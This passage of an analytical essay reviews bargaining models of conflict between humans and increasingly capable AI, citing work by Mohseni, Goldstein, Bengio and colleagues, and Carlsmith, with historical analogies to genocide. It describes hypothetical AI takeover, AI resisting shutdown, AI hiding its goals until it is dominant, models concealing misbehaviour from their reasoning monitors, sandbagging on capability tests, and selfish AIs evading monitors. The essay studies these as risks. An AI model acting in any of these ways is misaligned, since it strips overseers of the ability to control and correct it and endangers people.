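Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines this problem with a model of bargaining. The model asks when a peaceful agreement would leave people better off than they were before AI. They have two kinds of leverage, namely the work the AI would lose without them and the damage they could do to it if talks failed. An AI that does not care about people will accept such an agreement only if

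x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before, θ is the share of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the share it would lose in a conflict. Suppose people need 20 per cent of resources, and the AI could produce 85 per cent of its output alone and would lose 10 per cent in a conflict. Their leverage is 25 per cent, so a good agreement is possible, though a skilled bargainer might still give them less. If the AI learns to produce 95 per cent of its output alone, their leverage falls to 15 per cent and no such agreement is possible.

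If nobody can punish a dominant AI, γ is close to zero and people can bargain only with their usefulness. Once the AI can do everything without them, they stay as well off as before only if it is aligned with them, meaning that it values their welfare as an end in itself. Mohseni measures alignment as a weight between 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, and 1, for one that cares only about people. For a fully independent AI, the weight must be more than κx/(κx + b), where κ is what the AI could produce for its own goal with all the world's resources, x is the share of those resources that people need, and b is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the paper's calculations. If people need a tenth of resources, the minimum weight is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000.

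These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two kinds of benefit. The rise toward 1 also depends on the AI having insatiable goals, so that it can always use more land and energy. An AI that could get enough would need to care about people much less.

Mohseni's result is about people becoming worse off than they were before AI, which is far short of extermination, since an AI could leave them poor and powerless but alive. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett, who argues that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them, and accepts that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. The danger arises if the AI wants the resources people live on. It might take their land and energy without wanting to hurt them, or outbid them. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work,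 although nobody set out to destroy them.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, so the model does not prove that AI will stop needing them. Mohseni allows that the assumption may be wrong if the economy keeps creating new tasks for humans. Even an AI that can prove theorems will depend on people until it can mine ore, make chips and repair power stations without human hands.

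Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also find that AIs' dependence on humans offers some protection. In their model, AIs that share software and hardware can all fail together, and humans help to restore them. If the AIs cannot restore themselves, any decline in the human population weakens them too, so their harmful influence shrinks and human numbers never fall to zero. If the AIs can recover without help, this protection disappears, and people can die out even while natural selection still favours some helpful behaviour.

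Their AIs do not plan, however. They spread or die out according to how they behave, as plants and animals do. An AI that could plan might treat its dependence on people as a weakness and try to end it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that this would be rational for any AI that wanted to preserve itself, because humans might otherwise turn it off, and that in the extreme case it would eliminate them to be certain. They point out that a predator would harm itself by hunting its prey to extinction, but they think AI may be more like an invasive species that competes for the same place in an ecosystem, since companies are designing it to do what people do.

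### Bargaining before one side can win

An AI would presumably go through a period when it was powerful but could still lose. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model from political science to study AI with roughly human-level power. In the model, two sides dispute a stock of resources, and war destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both.

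Wars still happen when the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI:

- Nobody has fought such a war before, and an AI's abilities are hard to measure.
- AIs may grow stronger quickly, so people cannot trust them to honour today's terms tomorrow and may want to attack while they can still win.
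- The two sides may lack shared limits, such as sparing each other's cities, because AIs may have no cities or civilians.

He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, and even giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica so that both sides have a border to respect.

He limits the analysis to AI of about human strength because a far stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. In the model, if the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources, the AI can expect about 98 per cent of them from fighting and people about 1 per cent. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but it would leave people with between 1 and 2 per cent.

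Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. Two countries with nuclear weapons can stay at peace because each knows the other could destroy it. If one finds a way to win with near certainty, the other loses that protection. They expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal only until it can take over, and to have good reason to hide its goals until then.

Threats would be hard to use even during this period. Horthy took Allied threats seriously in 1944 once he expected the Allies to win. An AI that expected to become dominant would have less reason to give way. Threats can also lead to concealment. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it, much as Rwanda's leaders tried to hide the killing when France complained about publicity. Mohseni describes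 a related problem with tests. If people halt any AI that proves highly capable, and hiding ability is easy enough, capable AIs will deliberately do badly on the tests, including those that mean no harm.

Third parties could therefore do the most to restrain an AI before it became dominant. Governments could still punish its developers, cut off its chips or electricity, or help one another to shut it down. They might not, because the volunteer's dilemma applies here too, and a government that hoped to benefit from the AI might act as its patron.

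### How far the comparison with human killers goes

Dominance would remove a motive for killing as well as a restraint. Many perpetrators of genocide believed, or persuaded their followers, that their victims threatened them. Rwanda's extremists presented ordinary Tutsi as allies of an invading army. An AI that no one could defeat would not need to fear anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe a self-preserving AI that kills because people might switch it off, but an AI that people could still switch off would not be fully dominant. On this reasoning, the most dangerous AI may be one that is strong enough to kill everyone but unsure of keeping its power, perhaps because people could build a rival.

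Removing fear does not remove competition for resources, which requires neither hostility nor feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat, since developers train these systems to pursue complex strategies whether or not they experience anything.

Human killers also needed other humans, who could refuse. An AI that ran its own factories and weapons would not face this restraint unless its copies disagreed. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which some leave a share of resources to people and others keep everything. The selfish ones use the extra resources to spread, and they take over unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give away. If the generous AIs give up 10 per cent, while monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take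 15 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is only 7.5 per cent, so the selfish ones still take over. If the monitors come from the same population of AIs, enforcement also weakens as the selfish ones spread. Disagreement among copies would therefore protect people only if the AIs that cared about them could reliably punish the rest.

Carlsmith discusses a similar comparison, in which AI has the kind of power over humans that humans now have over chimpanzees. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", mainly because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process of building AI. The same difference weakens any inference from dictators to AI. Developers can try to shape what an AI wants before it has any power, whereas nobody designed Pol Pot's motives, and foreign governments could only try to change his incentives once he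 was in power. Carlsmith leaves open whether developers' control will be good enough.
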